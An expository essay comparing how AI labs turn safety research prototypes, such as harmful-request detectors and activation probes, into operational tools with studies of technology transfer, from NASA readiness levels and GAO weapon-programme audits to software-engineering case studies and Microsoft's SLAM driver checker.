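# How AI labs turn safety research into working tools, compared with studies of technology transfer

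## Readiness levels and the path from a prototype to a lab's release pipeline

Technology transfer is the movement of a technique from the people who invented it to people who use it in their ordinary work. At AI labs, the companies that build large AI models, these techniques include safety tools, meaning software that detects misuse, tests a model before release or monitors its behaviour afterwards. Researchers at the labs publish many of these tools as research prototypes, which are working versions that show an idea can work, usually on data the researchers chose. An operational tool runs routinely on real traffic or real releases, has an owner, and produces output that changes what the lab does. Some prototypes become operational tools and others stall. Engineers in spaceflight and defence faced the same problem decades earlier and built a scale to describe it.

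A researcher who wants to detect requests for help with building a weapon might gather a few thousand harmful and harmless chatbot requests and train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs or outputs into classes. If it correctly sorts nearly all the examples she kept out of training, she has a prototype, which is enough for a paper. The operational version has to sort every request that arrives, in any language, without a delay that users notice. Somebody also has to decide what happens to flagged requests, answer customers whose harmless questions the detector blocked, and repair it when it fails, including on weekends.

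A detector's mistakes are harder to review at scale, even if its error rate stays the same. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector wrongly flags. At one percent, a test on 1,000 harmless requests produces about ten mistakes, which a researcher can read in a few minutes. A service that receives a million harmless requests a day produces about 10,000 mistakes a day. The error rate may also change because of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build a tool and the data it processes in use. The researcher's examples may be short and in English, while real users paste in whole documents, misspell words and switch languages halfway through. An error rate measured on the researcher's examples is therefore weak evidence of the error rate in use.

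The detector can work on a model's activations, the large sets of numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes text, instead of on the text itself. A small classifier that takes activations as input is called a probe. Monitor is a broader term for any system that examines a model's behaviour, reasoning or activations while the model is in use and flags what looks wrong.

### NASA's nine levels

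NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived the first readiness scale in 1974, according to the agency's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. NASA did not formally define the scale's seven levels until 1989, and it moved to nine levels in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) traces the need for a scale to the "differing perceptions of the researchers and the mission planners" about when a technology had been proven ready.

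Mankins (1995) gave the first detailed description of the nine levels in *Technology Readiness Levels*, a NASA white paper of a few pages. The examples below are his.

| Level | What engineers must have done | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported basic principles | Measuring how the strength of a new fibre varies with temperature |
| 2 | Worked out an application, still speculative | Proposing instruments that could use a new superconductor |
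| 3 | Confirmed the critical function by analysis and laboratory experiment | Bringing a hydrogen propellant to the required state in a laboratory |
| 4 | Made the basic parts work together in a laboratory | Running a new avionics algorithm on bench-top parts with simulated inputs |
| 5 | Tested the parts with realistic supporting equipment in a relevant environment | Putting a solar array in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
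| 6 | Demonstrated a representative prototype in a relevant environment | Flying a small-scale radiator on the Space Shuttle |
| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype at or near full scale in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | Completed the actual system and qualified it by test | Loading and testing new control software on the Hubble telescope in orbit |
| 9 | Operated the actual system successfully on missions | Fixing small faults in the first 30 days after launch |

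The physical principle can stay the same from level 3 to level 9, while engineers assemble more of the final system and test it in conditions closer to real use. The radiator at level 6 shows why test conditions matter. It cools a spacecraft with liquid droplets, and whether it works depends on the combined effects of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature. No laboratory on the ground provides all three at once, so the only relevant environment for testing the radiator is space.

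Mankins also estimated a rough cost for each level. The first two cost a project almost nothing, because general science budgets pay for them. Level 4 probably costs several times as much as level 3, level 5 several times as much as level 4, and level 8 is typically the most expensive of all. By the middle of the scale, a project has therefore spent only a small part of what it will need. Mankins wrote that the demonstrations at levels 6 and 7 serve more to give managers confidence than to answer research questions. Some technologies skip these demonstrations, but all those that end up in a real system go through levels 8 and 9.

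### The valley of death

American science-policy writers call the stretch between a working prototype and a funded product, where many projects end, the "valley of death." *The Private Sector's Role in the Scientific Enterprise*, a House of Representatives committee report from the late 1990s, used the phrase for the gap between federally funded basic research and industry-funded applied research and development.

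Branscomb and Auerswald's *An Analysis of Funding for Early-Stage Technology Development* (2002), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places the valley for a single project between proof of principle and reduction to practice. Proof of principle means that a team has shown, in a research setting, that a model of a possible product can perform its function. Reduction to practice means that the team has a working model that meets fixed specifications, made by a process similar to the eventual production process, and can promise a cost and schedule that investors will believe. At one of their workshops, Gerald Adolph of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton said that, for a manager, a project is in the valley when it has become expensive enough for management to ask what the company will get for the money, but it is still too early to answer.

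Branscomb and Auerswald disliked the metaphor because a valley of death is barren, while this stage is full of competing ideas and firms, some of which survive. They proposed "Darwinian Sea" instead, which is less widely used. Adolph's version fits a safety tool at an AI lab rather well, because the inventors and the people who would pay for the next step work for the same company. Our researcher's detector has passed its test. The next step takes engineers, computing capacity and a patient product team, and the return is prevented harm, which is hard to present in a budget request. Software firms also rarely paid for this stage, at least when NIST published the study. Its Booz Allen team estimated that American companies put about 9 percent of their research and development money, or some $13 billion a year, into early-stage technology outside their existing business, and that the share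 in computer software was essentially zero.

### What immaturity costs

A maturity scale is useful only if a technology's maturity at the start of product development is related to the product's later results. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress and was then called the General Accounting Office, examined this in *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). Its auditors studied 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from the carmaker Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. They asked the managers of each technology what readiness level it had reached when it entered product development. The answers ranged from 2 to 9. For four products, the auditors could compare those levels with later results.

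| Product | Levels of key technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-armour munition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar | 8 | None | None |

Two programmes in the bad rows, the BAT and the Comanche, started with immature technology. The BAT was supposed to find tanks from a great distance by their sound. When the Army launched the programme, the acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army did not build a prototype until more than six years later. The Comanche's integrated avionics and infrared night-vision sensor both started at level 3. About ten years later, neither had passed level 5.

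The comparison covers only four products and has other weaknesses. The auditors chose the commercial firms because they were good at developing products quickly. The managers rated their technologies when they already knew how things had gone. GAO noted that the Comanche suffered from changes of scope, funding and pace unrelated to immature technology. Larger studies have found a similar pattern, though. Olechowski and colleagues cite one of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies were at level 7 or above when system development began kept almost exactly to their schedules and budgets. The rest averaged 32 percent growth in development cost and 20 months of delay. Some of that difference probably arose because easier projects reach high levels sooner. Olechowski and colleagues also cite work that found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and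 programme performance, which suggests that the benefit comes from the testing and that the paperwork adds little.

GAO's *Best Practices* (2006), published seven years after the agency's first study, reported that 90 percent of 52 major weapon programmes had still started with immature technologies. This was partly because the Defense Department typically did not fund its science organisations to take a technology beyond readiness level 5, so the inventors had to attach it to a weapon programme to fund the next step, whether or not it was ready. Studies of technology transfer offer further reasons besides funding.

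High readiness does not guarantee adoption. Ford brought a night-vision system for cars to readiness level 8, at which most of the leading firms would allow a technology into a product. The Jaguar team turned it down because it missed the cost target. GAO counted this as a success of the process because the product managers had the authority to refuse.

### A version for machine learning

A machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data, so testing it under realistic conditions largely means testing it on realistic data. Lavin and Renard (2020) rewrote the NASA scale on that basis in *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML*, and Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) developed it in detail in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. Their scale runs from 0 to 9.

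Levels 0 to 2 belong to research. A team states an idea, tries it on sample data that may be synthetic, and then runs it in a testbed made of public benchmarks or simulations. At level 3 it rewrites the code to a decent standard. Level 4 is the first to require real, representative data, and teams reportedly discover there how clean research data differs from noisy real data. Level 5 is the handoff from research to product. Engineers write code fit for users at level 6, connect it to existing production systems at level 7, and test it in its final form at level 8. At level 9 it is in use, and they watch it for signs of decay.

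Each level ends with a review, and the review panel grows as the technology advances. At level 0, the head of the research group decides alone. Colleagues on the research team join at level 1 and engineers at level 3. In many organisations, product managers first hear of the work at level 4. By level 8, the panel includes everyone with a stake in the product. A short document called the "TRL card" accompanies the technology through the levels and records its data, assumptions and known failures, so that people other than the inventors have this knowledge.

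Lavin and colleagues locate the valley of death at level 5. They think the review at that level should be hard to pass because it commits the organisation to pay for everything that follows. They observe that many projects pass level 4 and then wait for a better time that may not come. In others, machine-learning engineers skip the handoff and push a model straight into deployment without the integration work.

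Under their rule, a whole system's level is the lowest level among its parts. In the detector of harmful requests, for example, the classifier may have reached level 8, but if the queue in which people review flagged requests is still a script on one engineer's laptop, the whole system is at level 3.

The evidence for this framework is weaker than for NASA's. It consists of the authors' experience and worked examples, such as an optimisation algorithm that Lavin and Renard follow from its derivation to an application for positioning solar panels. None of these papers compares projects that used the levels with projects that did not.

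### What a single number hides

For their 2015 study, Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff who worked with readiness levels at seven organisations: NASA, Raytheon, BP, Bombardier, John Deere, Alstom and the consumer-electronics side of Google. They sorted the complaints into 15 kinds. The most basic complaint is that the scale rates components one at a time, while problems tend to arise when engineers join them. A systems engineer at Alstom said that a technology is not ready "unless it integrates with what's around it", and admitted that the company had found no way to write this into its procedure. A technology manager at BP blamed poor management of interfaces for many of the big mistakes he had seen in 18 years.

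The lowest-part rule does not fix this, and it can overstate or understate the remaining work. BP had a blowout preventer, the large valve assembly that seals an oil well in an emergency, with new outlet valves that nobody had tested under the sea. The valves were at level 3, so the rule put the whole preventer at level 3, which alarmed management. A quick trial in a pressure chamber would have raised the valves to level 5, so the rating made the remaining work look much larger than it was. The rule makes the remaining work look smaller than it is when every part has a high level but the parts have never run together.

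Other researchers have proposed a separate score for each interface and a formula that combines all the scores into one figure for the system. Engineers at John Deere tried the formula and gave up on it when the arithmetic made no sense to them. Ratings may also depend on who gives them. A John Deere manager said that whoever favours a technology will rate it higher than others do, and NASA (2023), in slides on its revision of the practice, conceded that people could read the old definitions in different ways.

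Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues (2020), in *Technology readiness levels*, later asked practitioners to rank the 15 problems, and they ranked those of system complexity, including integration, as the most critical. The interviews behind both studies were about hardware, but the objection probably applies more strongly to a safety tool, which has hardly any function apart from the model, the serving software and the staff around it. The levels are still useful for describing the conditions under which someone has shown that a technology works, but they are a poor measure of how much work remains.

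### The stages of a release pipeline

A lab puts a model into use through a release pipeline of training, testing, approval, deployment and monitoring. Safety tools enter it at different points. An automated test runs before approval, and a bad result can delay the release. A detector of harmful requests runs after deployment, and it typically reaches that point in four stages.

In an offline test, engineers run the detector on stored requests instead of live ones. If those requests are the researcher's own examples, the detector is at level 4 on NASA's scale, which means its parts work together in a laboratory. It is only at level 2 on the machine-learning scale, where level 4 requires real data. The detector reaches NASA's level 5 when the requests come from real traffic and people have labelled them, and level 6 when the complete prototype, with its thresholds and logs, runs inside a copy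 of the system that serves users.

The next stage is shadow mode, in which the detector runs silently on live traffic. It receives a copy of each request as it arrives and records a verdict, but the user gets the same answer as before. By NASA's definitions this is level 7, a prototype in the real environment, though Lavin and colleagues put shadow tests at level 8. The team learns how many flags to expect each day, how much computing the detector uses and how far real requests have shifted from the ones in the paper. People also read a sample of the flags to estimate how many are false. A tool can stay in shadow mode for a long time. It is not yet operational, because its output changes nothing, even if it runs every day and fills a dashboard.

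In the third stage, the detector can block or delay responses. A lab may begin with a small share of traffic (a canary test) and widen the share if nothing breaks. This is level 8 on both scales. Mistakes now affect users, so someone has to choose a threshold, knowing that a lower one stops more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Delaying is milder than blocking, since the system only holds a response until a slower classifier or a person has checked it. The team must also decide whether requests pass unchecked or the service stops if the detector fails. People who want harmful answers now have a reason to look for ways around the detector, a condition absent from earlier stages.

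A detector has full coverage when it applies to all the traffic the lab intends it for, including every language, every product, and business customers who reach the model through their own software. It reaches level 9 after a period of successful operation at full coverage, but it still needs monitoring. Lavin and colleagues want engineers to log the statistical properties of inputs and outputs from the first day, because a detector can get worse without anyone noticing, and the correct answers needed to check it often arrive late or have to come from people.

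A tool also drops to a lower readiness level when it or its surroundings change. Mankins wrote that an upgrade starts again at the appropriate lower level. According to Olechowski and colleagues, NASA's handbook reserves level 9 for an identical unit in an identical configuration and environment, and returns the same unit to level 5 if the configuration differs. On the machine-learning scale, any change to a component of a deployed system returns it to level 7 or below. Labs replace their models often, and the effect on a safety tool depends on what the tool reads. A classifier that reads text can move to a new model with new tests and perhaps some retraining. A probe reads the activations of one particular model, and the next model computes different ones, so engineers have to retrain the probe and repeat the later stages.

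## What studies of technology transfer found and what they predict

A readiness level shows how developed a technology is, but not why so many technologies stop partway. Researchers in software engineering and management have studied this question since the 1980s, mostly by collecting case histories and asking people about transfers they took part in. They looked at programming methods, development tools and working practices. These differ from safety tools at AI labs but share their main difficulty, which is that getting a busy team to rely on software is harder than copying it.

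### Seventeen years from idea to wide use

In *Software Technology Maturation* (1985), an early and much-cited study, Samuel Redwine and William Riddle measured how long new software ideas took to become common practice and asked what could shorten that time. Their case histories covered technologies of the 1960s and 1970s, including the Unix operating system and formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. They divided each history into six phases and dated the event that opened each phase. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes the phases and lists where 14 of the technologies stood in 1985.

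| Phase | What opens it | Technologies in this phase in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | Investigation of ideas | None |
| 2. Concept formulation | A key idea or a clear statement of the problem | None |
| 3. Development and extension | A clear solution in a paper or demonstration | Software metrics, a Defense Department standard |
| 4. Internal enhancement | A usable version | Knowledge-based systems |
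| 5. External enhancement | Use outside the group that developed it | Formal verification, cost models and three others |
| 6. Popularisation | Substantial evidence of value | Unix, compiler construction and four others |

The technologies studied took an average of 17 years to become ready to spread through the profession, with a range of 11 to 23. About 7.5 of the 17 years came after developers had a usable version. Pfleeger (1999), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, counts from concept formulation, whereas Locklear counts from basic research, so the totals are uncertain by the length of one phase.

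A bigger problem with the average is that it probably depends on a handful of complete histories, because only six of the 14 technologies had reached the last phase by 1985 and the slower ones were still unfinished. Pfleeger objected that Redwine and Riddle used "technology" for things as different as an operating system and an Air Force regulation. They also measured popularisation by use in 40 and then 70 percent of the whole software community, which she disliked because many good techniques suit only part of it. Redwine and Riddle thought they had too few cases to establish a typical timeline. AI labs replace their models in far less time than the average, so the share of time spent in each phase is more useful than the total.

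Redwine and Riddle also looked for conditions that had stopped or sped up the process. They concluded that promoting a technology was nearly pointless unless its developers had thought it through, users recognised the need for it and could adapt it to their own practice, and people elsewhere had reported good experience with it. Adoption also required training and committed managers. It slowed, but did not stop, when the technology was hard to learn or when people who had run the old process competently for years were uncomfortable with the change. When a crucial need was plain to everyone, adoption was almost immediate.

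### Evidence that practitioners accept

Pfleeger's model divides the work of technology transfer into creating, evaluating, packaging and diffusing a technique. In a preliminary evaluation, the first users find out whether the technique solves the problem it was meant for. In an advanced evaluation, people examine the evidence to see in which situations the technique worked and whether the studies agree. Packaging means adding tools, manuals and training. Diffusion means promoting the technique to the people who would benefit, who may be a small part of the profession.

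The evidence a researcher gathers in the preliminary round of evaluation often fails to persuade the people in the advanced round. Pfleeger cites a 1998 survey in which Zelkowitz, Wallace and Binkley asked roughly 90 researchers and practitioners which methods they trusted for validating a new technology. Practitioners valued case studies, field studies and replicated experiments, provided that these resembled their own environment. Researchers preferred methods they could carry out alone in a laboratory, such as proofs and simulations. The inventor of the harmful-request detector from the previous section would have the same problem, because she has an accuracy figure on examples she held back from training, while a product team would ask how many of its customers the detector would have blocked on a recent day.

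Good evidence does not ensure adoption. A study of 608 organisations by Fichman and Kemerer, also cited by Pfleeger, found that practitioners adopted object-oriented programming languages when something made them easier to learn, such as having colleagues who already knew them.

Organisations also adopt techniques without good evidence. The US Defense Department made Ada its standard programming language because the benefits seemed too obvious to need careful testing. The British Ministry of Defence insisted on formal methods for safety-critical software despite little evidence of how much they helped. Everett Rogers, a sociologist who studied how new ideas spread, sorted adopters by speed, from the innovators (the first 2.5 percent) to the laggards (the last 16 percent). Pfleeger connects his work to such orders, and expects laggards to adopt a technology mostly when they are ordered to.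 Yet she also lists a mandate across organisations among the things that inhibit transfer. An order can make a tool available to everyone, but companies have trained developers in methods that the developers then did not use, or did not use properly.

### A method that reached practice

*A Model for Technology Transfer in Practice*, by Gorschek and three co-authors (2006), follows one technique into use. The researchers worked with two companies in Sweden: Danaher Motion Särö, which makes control equipment for automated vehicles, and a development centre of the engineering group ABB. Both companies were struggling with requirements (statements of what a product must do), which arrived in large numbers and at every level of detail. The researchers developed a method for sorting the requirements, and the paper describes its transfer in seven steps.

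The researchers first observed how the companies worked, then agreed on a research agenda with middle managers there, and then designed the method with practitioners. Graduate students tried it in a university laboratory. Next, in what the team calls static validation, staff and upper management looked at the method in seminars and interviews without using it. The method was then tried in pilot projects, or dynamic validation, and finally released in stages.

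The method passed the laboratory test, but practitioners at the seminars found it too heavy, and the researchers cut about 15 percent of its contents. They decided that a smaller method with good-enough results was better than a larger one that nobody would use. For a detector, the equivalent would be to spend an afternoon showing a page of sample flags to the people who will have to review them, before anyone connects the detector to live traffic.

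In the first pilot, at Danaher, researchers and a company project manager used the method on about 75 requirements. The second pilot was a real development project with 18 developers, which took about four months and 3,500 hours of work. The researchers did not take part in it. Few new problems came up in either pilot, though users asked for better tools and more training. Danaher then decided to make the method part of its official process. ABB began with a trial on one large project, but the results were not yet available when the article appeared.

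Ownership of the method moved from the researchers to the company during this process. Gorschek's team argued that a company's own champions must take over a method at release, because researchers cannot be around often enough to help. Users who get stuck and can't get help quickly will probably go back to their old way of working. The users' main document was a five-page quick-reference guide.

This is a single success described by its participants, two of whom worked for the companies. They had no comparison group, added steps as they went along, and drew their lessons "in perfect hindsight". The 15 percent figure is still useful evidence that a laboratory test and a conversation with users can reveal different faults in the same design.

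### What practitioners ask for

*Approaches, success factors, and barriers for technology transfer in software engineering* (Brings, Daun and colleagues, 2018) is a systematic review of 70 relevant papers, selected from 3,070. Most of the approaches relied on direct collaboration between universities and companies, or on teaching new techniques in degree courses and industrial training. Empirical evidence, maturity and adaptability seemed to be important preconditions for success. The important barriers seemed to be social and organisational.

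Researchers write most such papers, so the review mainly shows what researchers believe. *An industry survey on approaches, success factors, and barriers for technology transfer* (Daun, Brings and colleagues, 2023) found that industry professionals held different views. They did not consider collaborating with academia or taking part in empirical evaluations important. They wanted company-run pilot projects and experts they could reach at every phase.

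That finding is partly compatible with Gorschek's model, even though the model depends on collaboration. The second Danaher pilot was a company-run project, and at the release stage champions in both companies served as the experts on hand. The professionals seem to reject being subjects in somebody else's study. A research team at an AI lab may get a similar answer if it asks a product team to "help evaluate" a monitor.

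Diebold, Vetrò and Méndez Fernández (2015), in *An Exploratory Study on Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, surveyed participants in two large German projects on embedded systems, the computers built into cars, trains and aircraft. Respondents were asked how long a finished research result takes to reach use in industry. Their answers averaged two to three years, and the most common was one year. They also reported that results had to be adapted to each company before anyone could use them, which the researchers proposed as a hypothesis for later testing. Only 22 people completed the questionnaire, and a third of those who reached the question about time had no answer.

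One mundane obstacle is the choice of programming language. In *Towards Improving Industrial Adoption*, von Nostitz-Wallwitz, Krüger and Leich (2018) surveyed 89 programmers and found that 51 percent of those in industry could not choose their language, and another 26 percent could choose only in part. Among researchers, 42 percent could choose freely. A researcher with a free choice can pick whatever language makes her prototype easiest to write, but a company that wants to use the prototype may then have to rewrite it before testing whether it is any good.

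### Transfer inside one firm

A safety tool at an AI lab usually moves between teams that share an employer. Management researchers have found that such moves are often difficult, even though no contract or secrecy agreement stands in the way.

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that an organisation's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the organisation already knows. A company's own research therefore produces results and also makes the company better at using other people's. The idea also applies to a team. Engineers who have trained and maintained classifiers can judge a new one, notice when its outputs look odd and repair it, while engineers without that experience may be unable to tell a good classifier from a bad one and may not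 know what to ask.

Szulanski (1996), in *Exploring Internal Stickiness*, tested this idea against others. He studied 122 attempts to transfer a best practice, meaning a way of working that one part of a firm does better than the rest, within eight companies. "Stickiness" is his word for the difficulty of such a transfer. He measured it by how often participants met problems that their routines could not handle, since a transfer without difficulty leaves people nothing to remark on. He looked for these problems at four stages:

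- initiation, up to the decision to transfer;
- implementation, up to the first day of use;
- ramp-up, while the recipient struggles to reach satisfactory results;
- integration, when use becomes routine.

He tested nine possible causes against these measures of difficulty, including an unmotivated source, an unmotivated recipient, a practice without a record of success, and a recipient with little absorptive capacity. He ran a canonical correlation analysis on 271 observations of the 122 transfers. This method finds the weighted combination of the causes and the weighted combination of the measures that correlate most strongly with each other.

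Szulanski found that three barriers hindered transfer more than poor motivation did. The recipient lacked absorptive capacity (the ability to take in and use new knowledge), nobody could say exactly why the practice worked (causal ambiguity), or the source and recipient found it hard to communicate and were not close (an arduous relationship). Managers tend to blame motivation, either the source's reluctance to share or the recipient's dislike of anything "not invented here".

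Causal ambiguity should be severe for machine-learning tools. A classifier's inventors may know that a mixture of training data works without knowing which part of it matters. When the classifier fails on a new model, the team that inherited it has little information for working out why.

The analysis finds correlations, and people who remember a transfer as painful may also remember the other team as difficult. Unlike a research prototype, each practice Szulanski studied had already worked well in some part of the company. He expected unproven knowledge to be harder to transfer, but a sample of best practices is a poor test of that. The lack of a track record could be a bigger barrier at AI labs than it was in his eight companies.

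Close contact between the teams should help with an arduous relationship. Pfleeger reports that in one comparison of ways to transfer technology, personal contact between developer and user was the most common and most effective. NASA rarely used personal contact, and most of its successful software transfers happened outside the channels it had set up for them. Diebold and colleagues found that their respondents used meetings and staff exchanges far more often than licences and standards.

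It is less clear whether recipients should adapt what they receive. Gorschek's team considered tailoring essential. In *Stickiness and the Adaptation of Organizational Practices*, Jensen and Szulanski expected adaptation to ease transfers across national borders, but found that it made them significantly harder in data on 122 internal transfers. One possible explanation is that people adapt a practice most when it fits badly. Another is that each change removes something that mattered, and causal ambiguity keeps people from noticing until later. A lab that trims a detector to save computing time also risks removing something important without noticing at first.

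### Innovations that prevent a future harm

Rogers proposed that people adopt an innovation faster if it is clearly better than what they have, fits their values and habits, is easy to understand, can be tried on a small scale, and produces results that others can see. A detector of harmful requests is easy to try on a small scale, since engineers can run it silently on a share of live traffic, but its results are hard for others to see.

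Rogers used the term "preventive innovations" for ideas such as seat belts, which people adopt now to reduce the chance of an unwanted event later. He found that they spread especially slowly. The reward is delayed and uncertain, and it is that something doesn't happen. A driver who buckles up and arrives safely learns nothing about whether the belt works, since she would almost certainly have arrived safely without it.

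Rogers's evidence came largely from individuals and from fields such as public health, and a company can in principle calculate expected losses better than a driver can. But at an AI lab, too, the drawbacks of a safeguard are easier to see than its benefits. Suppose the base rate, meaning the share of all requests that seek serious help with a weapon, is one in a million. The service in the previous section, which produces about 10,000 false flags a day, would then receive about one such request a day. Complaints about the false flags reach the product team that week, while nobody can be sure that the one blocked request would have led to anything.

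### Studies of companies that build AI

Three studies cover settings closer to the AI labs. One of them, *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), reports interviews with people at several dozen organisations about explanation tools, software that indicates why a model gave a particular output. Researchers often justify these tools as a way to make decisions transparent to the people affected, such as applicants who have been refused a loan. In most of the deployments the study found, however, machine-learning engineers used the explanations to debug their own models. The tools had spread to people who understood them, could act on the output the same day and sat close to those who installed them. This is roughly what absorptive capacity would predict, but it also means that a tool can succeed in a company without serving the purpose its inventors advertised.

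Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. Three obstacles recurred. Companies prioritised product launches, so ethics work competed with deadlines. They also rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements were hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the work depended on, so someone could spend months persuading a product team and then find that it no longer existed. Raising problems also carried some career risk. These are the workers' own accounts, and product managers might describe the same events differently. Safety tools may be easier to measure, since a detector at least produces numbers.

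*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six American universities. It drew on 1,178 such papers, selected from 9,439 on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on work before deployment, especially aligning and testing models. Attention to problems that appear in deployment, such as bias, declined. There were also large research gaps in high-risk areas of use, including medicine and finance.

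A count of papers cannot show what labs run internally, and companies have reasons not to disclose how their monitoring works. But if most published work stops before deployment, that still matters for transfer, because most published prototypes have been tested only under conditions their authors chose, and outsiders have few accounts of what happened to them afterwards.

### Five predictions

Most of these studies rely on people's memories of a project, which tend to be influenced by knowing how it ended. Most also examine projects that survived. Redwine and Riddle studied technologies prominent enough to have a recorded history, and Gorschek's team described a success. If failed projects had champions and training too, those factors explain less of the success than they seem to. Cases from AI labs probably have the same bias, since a lab has more reason to write about a tool it kept than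 one it dropped. The predictions below are therefore informed guesses about labs, and some have much better support than others.

1. The delay is long, and most of it comes after the idea works. The 17-year average supports a long delay. The rest depends on what "works" means. Measured from a usable version, the remaining 7.5 years are less than half of the total. Measured from the first clear demonstration, the years of development count as well and the share is larger, though the published averages do not say by how much. Mankins's cost estimates for NASA, which rise steeply from the middle of the readiness scale, point the same way. A tool that went into routine operation within a few months of its first convincing result would count against the prediction. So would one whose research phase took longer than everything that followed. Labs sometimes publish after they deploy, so the date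 of a paper can mislead.

2. Prototypes fail first on the conditions of use. Gorschek's method lost 15 percent of its contents after it had passed a laboratory test, Diebold and colleagues' respondents had to adapt research results to each company, and half of the industrial programmers in the 2018 survey could not choose their language. At a lab, the conditions would include speed, computing cost, unfamiliar kinds of text and the software around the model. The prediction fails for a tool that went live almost unchanged. It also fails if the underlying method turned out not to work even on the kind of data its authors had chosen.

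3. False alarms and disruption of work decide whether people keep a tool. The evidence on disruption is fairly consistent. Redwine and Riddle found that simple, minimally disruptive technologies spread more smoothly, and Gorschek's practitioners wanted a lighter method. None of the studies measured false alarms. That part is an inference, on the grounds that false alarms are the main way a detector interrupts people, as users of bug-finding tools know. Counterexamples would be a noisy tool that staff kept for years, or a quiet one that they dropped because it caught too little or cost too much to run.

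4. Transfer stalls without a receiving team that owns the tool and helped to shape it. Szulanski's results on absorptive capacity and arduous relationships are the best statistical evidence for any of the five, and the reorganisations in Ali and colleagues' interviews show how a lab could lose such a team. Ownership has better support than shaping. Daun and colleagues' professionals cared little for collaboration with academia, and Jensen and Szulanski found that adaptation can make a transfer harder. If a research team ran its own tool in production for years with no other owner, the prediction would be wrong. A tool that a product team adopted finished, without having had any say in its design, would count against the part about shaping.

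5. Tools against rare harms wait for a rule or an incident. This follows from Rogers's work on preventive innovations and from Pfleeger's examples of adoption by order. The studies say little about incidents directly, although Redwine and Riddle's observation that a plain and crucial need brings almost immediate adoption suggests why an incident would work. The prediction fails if a lab accepted real costs, such as slower answers or blocked customers, to guard against a harm that had not yet happened and that no rule required it to address. A lab's own safety policy is an awkward case, because the lab can write the policy in the same month that it installs the tool. It supports the prediction only if the policy came first and people at the lab treated it as binding.

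## Program analysis tools in software companies

Static analysis tools check a program's source code for mistakes without running the program. Researchers in universities and industry developed the more advanced ones, and from about 2000 several large software companies tried to make them a routine check on their own engineers' work. Participants published unusually frank accounts of what went wrong. Their experience is the best-documented precedent for an internal safety check at an AI lab, because both interrupt busy colleagues to prevent a harm that may never occur. Unlike bugs, however, people who want to misuse a model adapt to escape detection.

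### Missed bugs and false alarms

A static analysis tool checks many possible runs of a program together, whereas a test shows only what the program does on the inputs somebody thought to try. For example, the tool can check how a program uses locks, which keep two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. A program must acquire a lock before releasing it. Suppose a program acquires a lock only if a number x is above zero, does some work that doesn't change x, and then releases the lock only if x is above zero. This program is correct, but if the tool doesn't keep track of x, its analysis includes a run that releases the lock without acquiring it, so it reports a bug that can't happen.

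Engineers could make the tool track x, but it can't track everything, because a large program has too many variables and paths, and no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever reach a given faulty state. The tool therefore has to approximate. If it reports every path it can't rule out, developers get false alarms, and if it reports only near-certain bugs, it misses real ones. Researchers call an analysis sound when it misses no violation of the rule it checks, so a clean result proves that the program follows that rule.

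### SLAM and Static Driver Verifier

Device drivers are programs that connect hardware such as printers and disks to an operating system. *Thorough Static Analysis of Device Drivers* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2006) reports that bugs in drivers caused 85 percent of Windows XP's crashes. Users blamed Windows, although other companies had written many of the drivers.

At the end of 1999, Thomas Ball and Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research began designing a checker called SLAM. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* (Ball, Levin and Rajamani, 2011) describes how it works. SLAM builds a simplified copy of a driver. The copy has the same branches and loops, but its variables can only be true or false, and each stands for a fact such as "the lock is held". SLAM then searches every path through the copy. If no path breaks the rule, the driver can't break it either, because the copy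 allows everything the driver can do. If a path breaks the rule, SLAM checks whether the real driver could follow it. In the lock example the driver could not, so SLAM adds the fact "x is above zero" to the copy and searches again.

The method worked in the lab. In March 2001 SLAM found a bug in a floppy-disk driver that a Windows manager had chosen as its first test, and it later found seven previously unknown bugs. But Ball, Cook and colleagues (2004) admit in *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* that only a few experts could use it productively at that point. It had only a handful of rules and a rough model of the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system), and it depended on an old compiler.

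The Windows division hired two specialists in formal verification, Byron Cook and Vladimir Levin, and gave them offices in both organisations. SLAM had run on only about twenty drivers, and they soon found incomplete modules and rules that made it fail. A program manager from Windows also arrived, expecting the research to be finished. Ball and his co-authors gave their account of this period, autumn 2002, the heading "Descent into Chaos".

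They wrote that the project most lacked a statement of how its success would be measured. Nar Ganapathy, Cook and Levin's manager in Windows, helped to write one. It named drivers the tool had to handle, limited its time and memory, and allowed one false error in every four reports. Cook also spent several weeks persuading the division to assign a tester. The team had to replace a theorem prover, one of SLAM's main components, because its licence did not permit release. By early 2004, six people in Windows were working full-time on the product, Static Driver Verifier, and its two inventors only gave advice.

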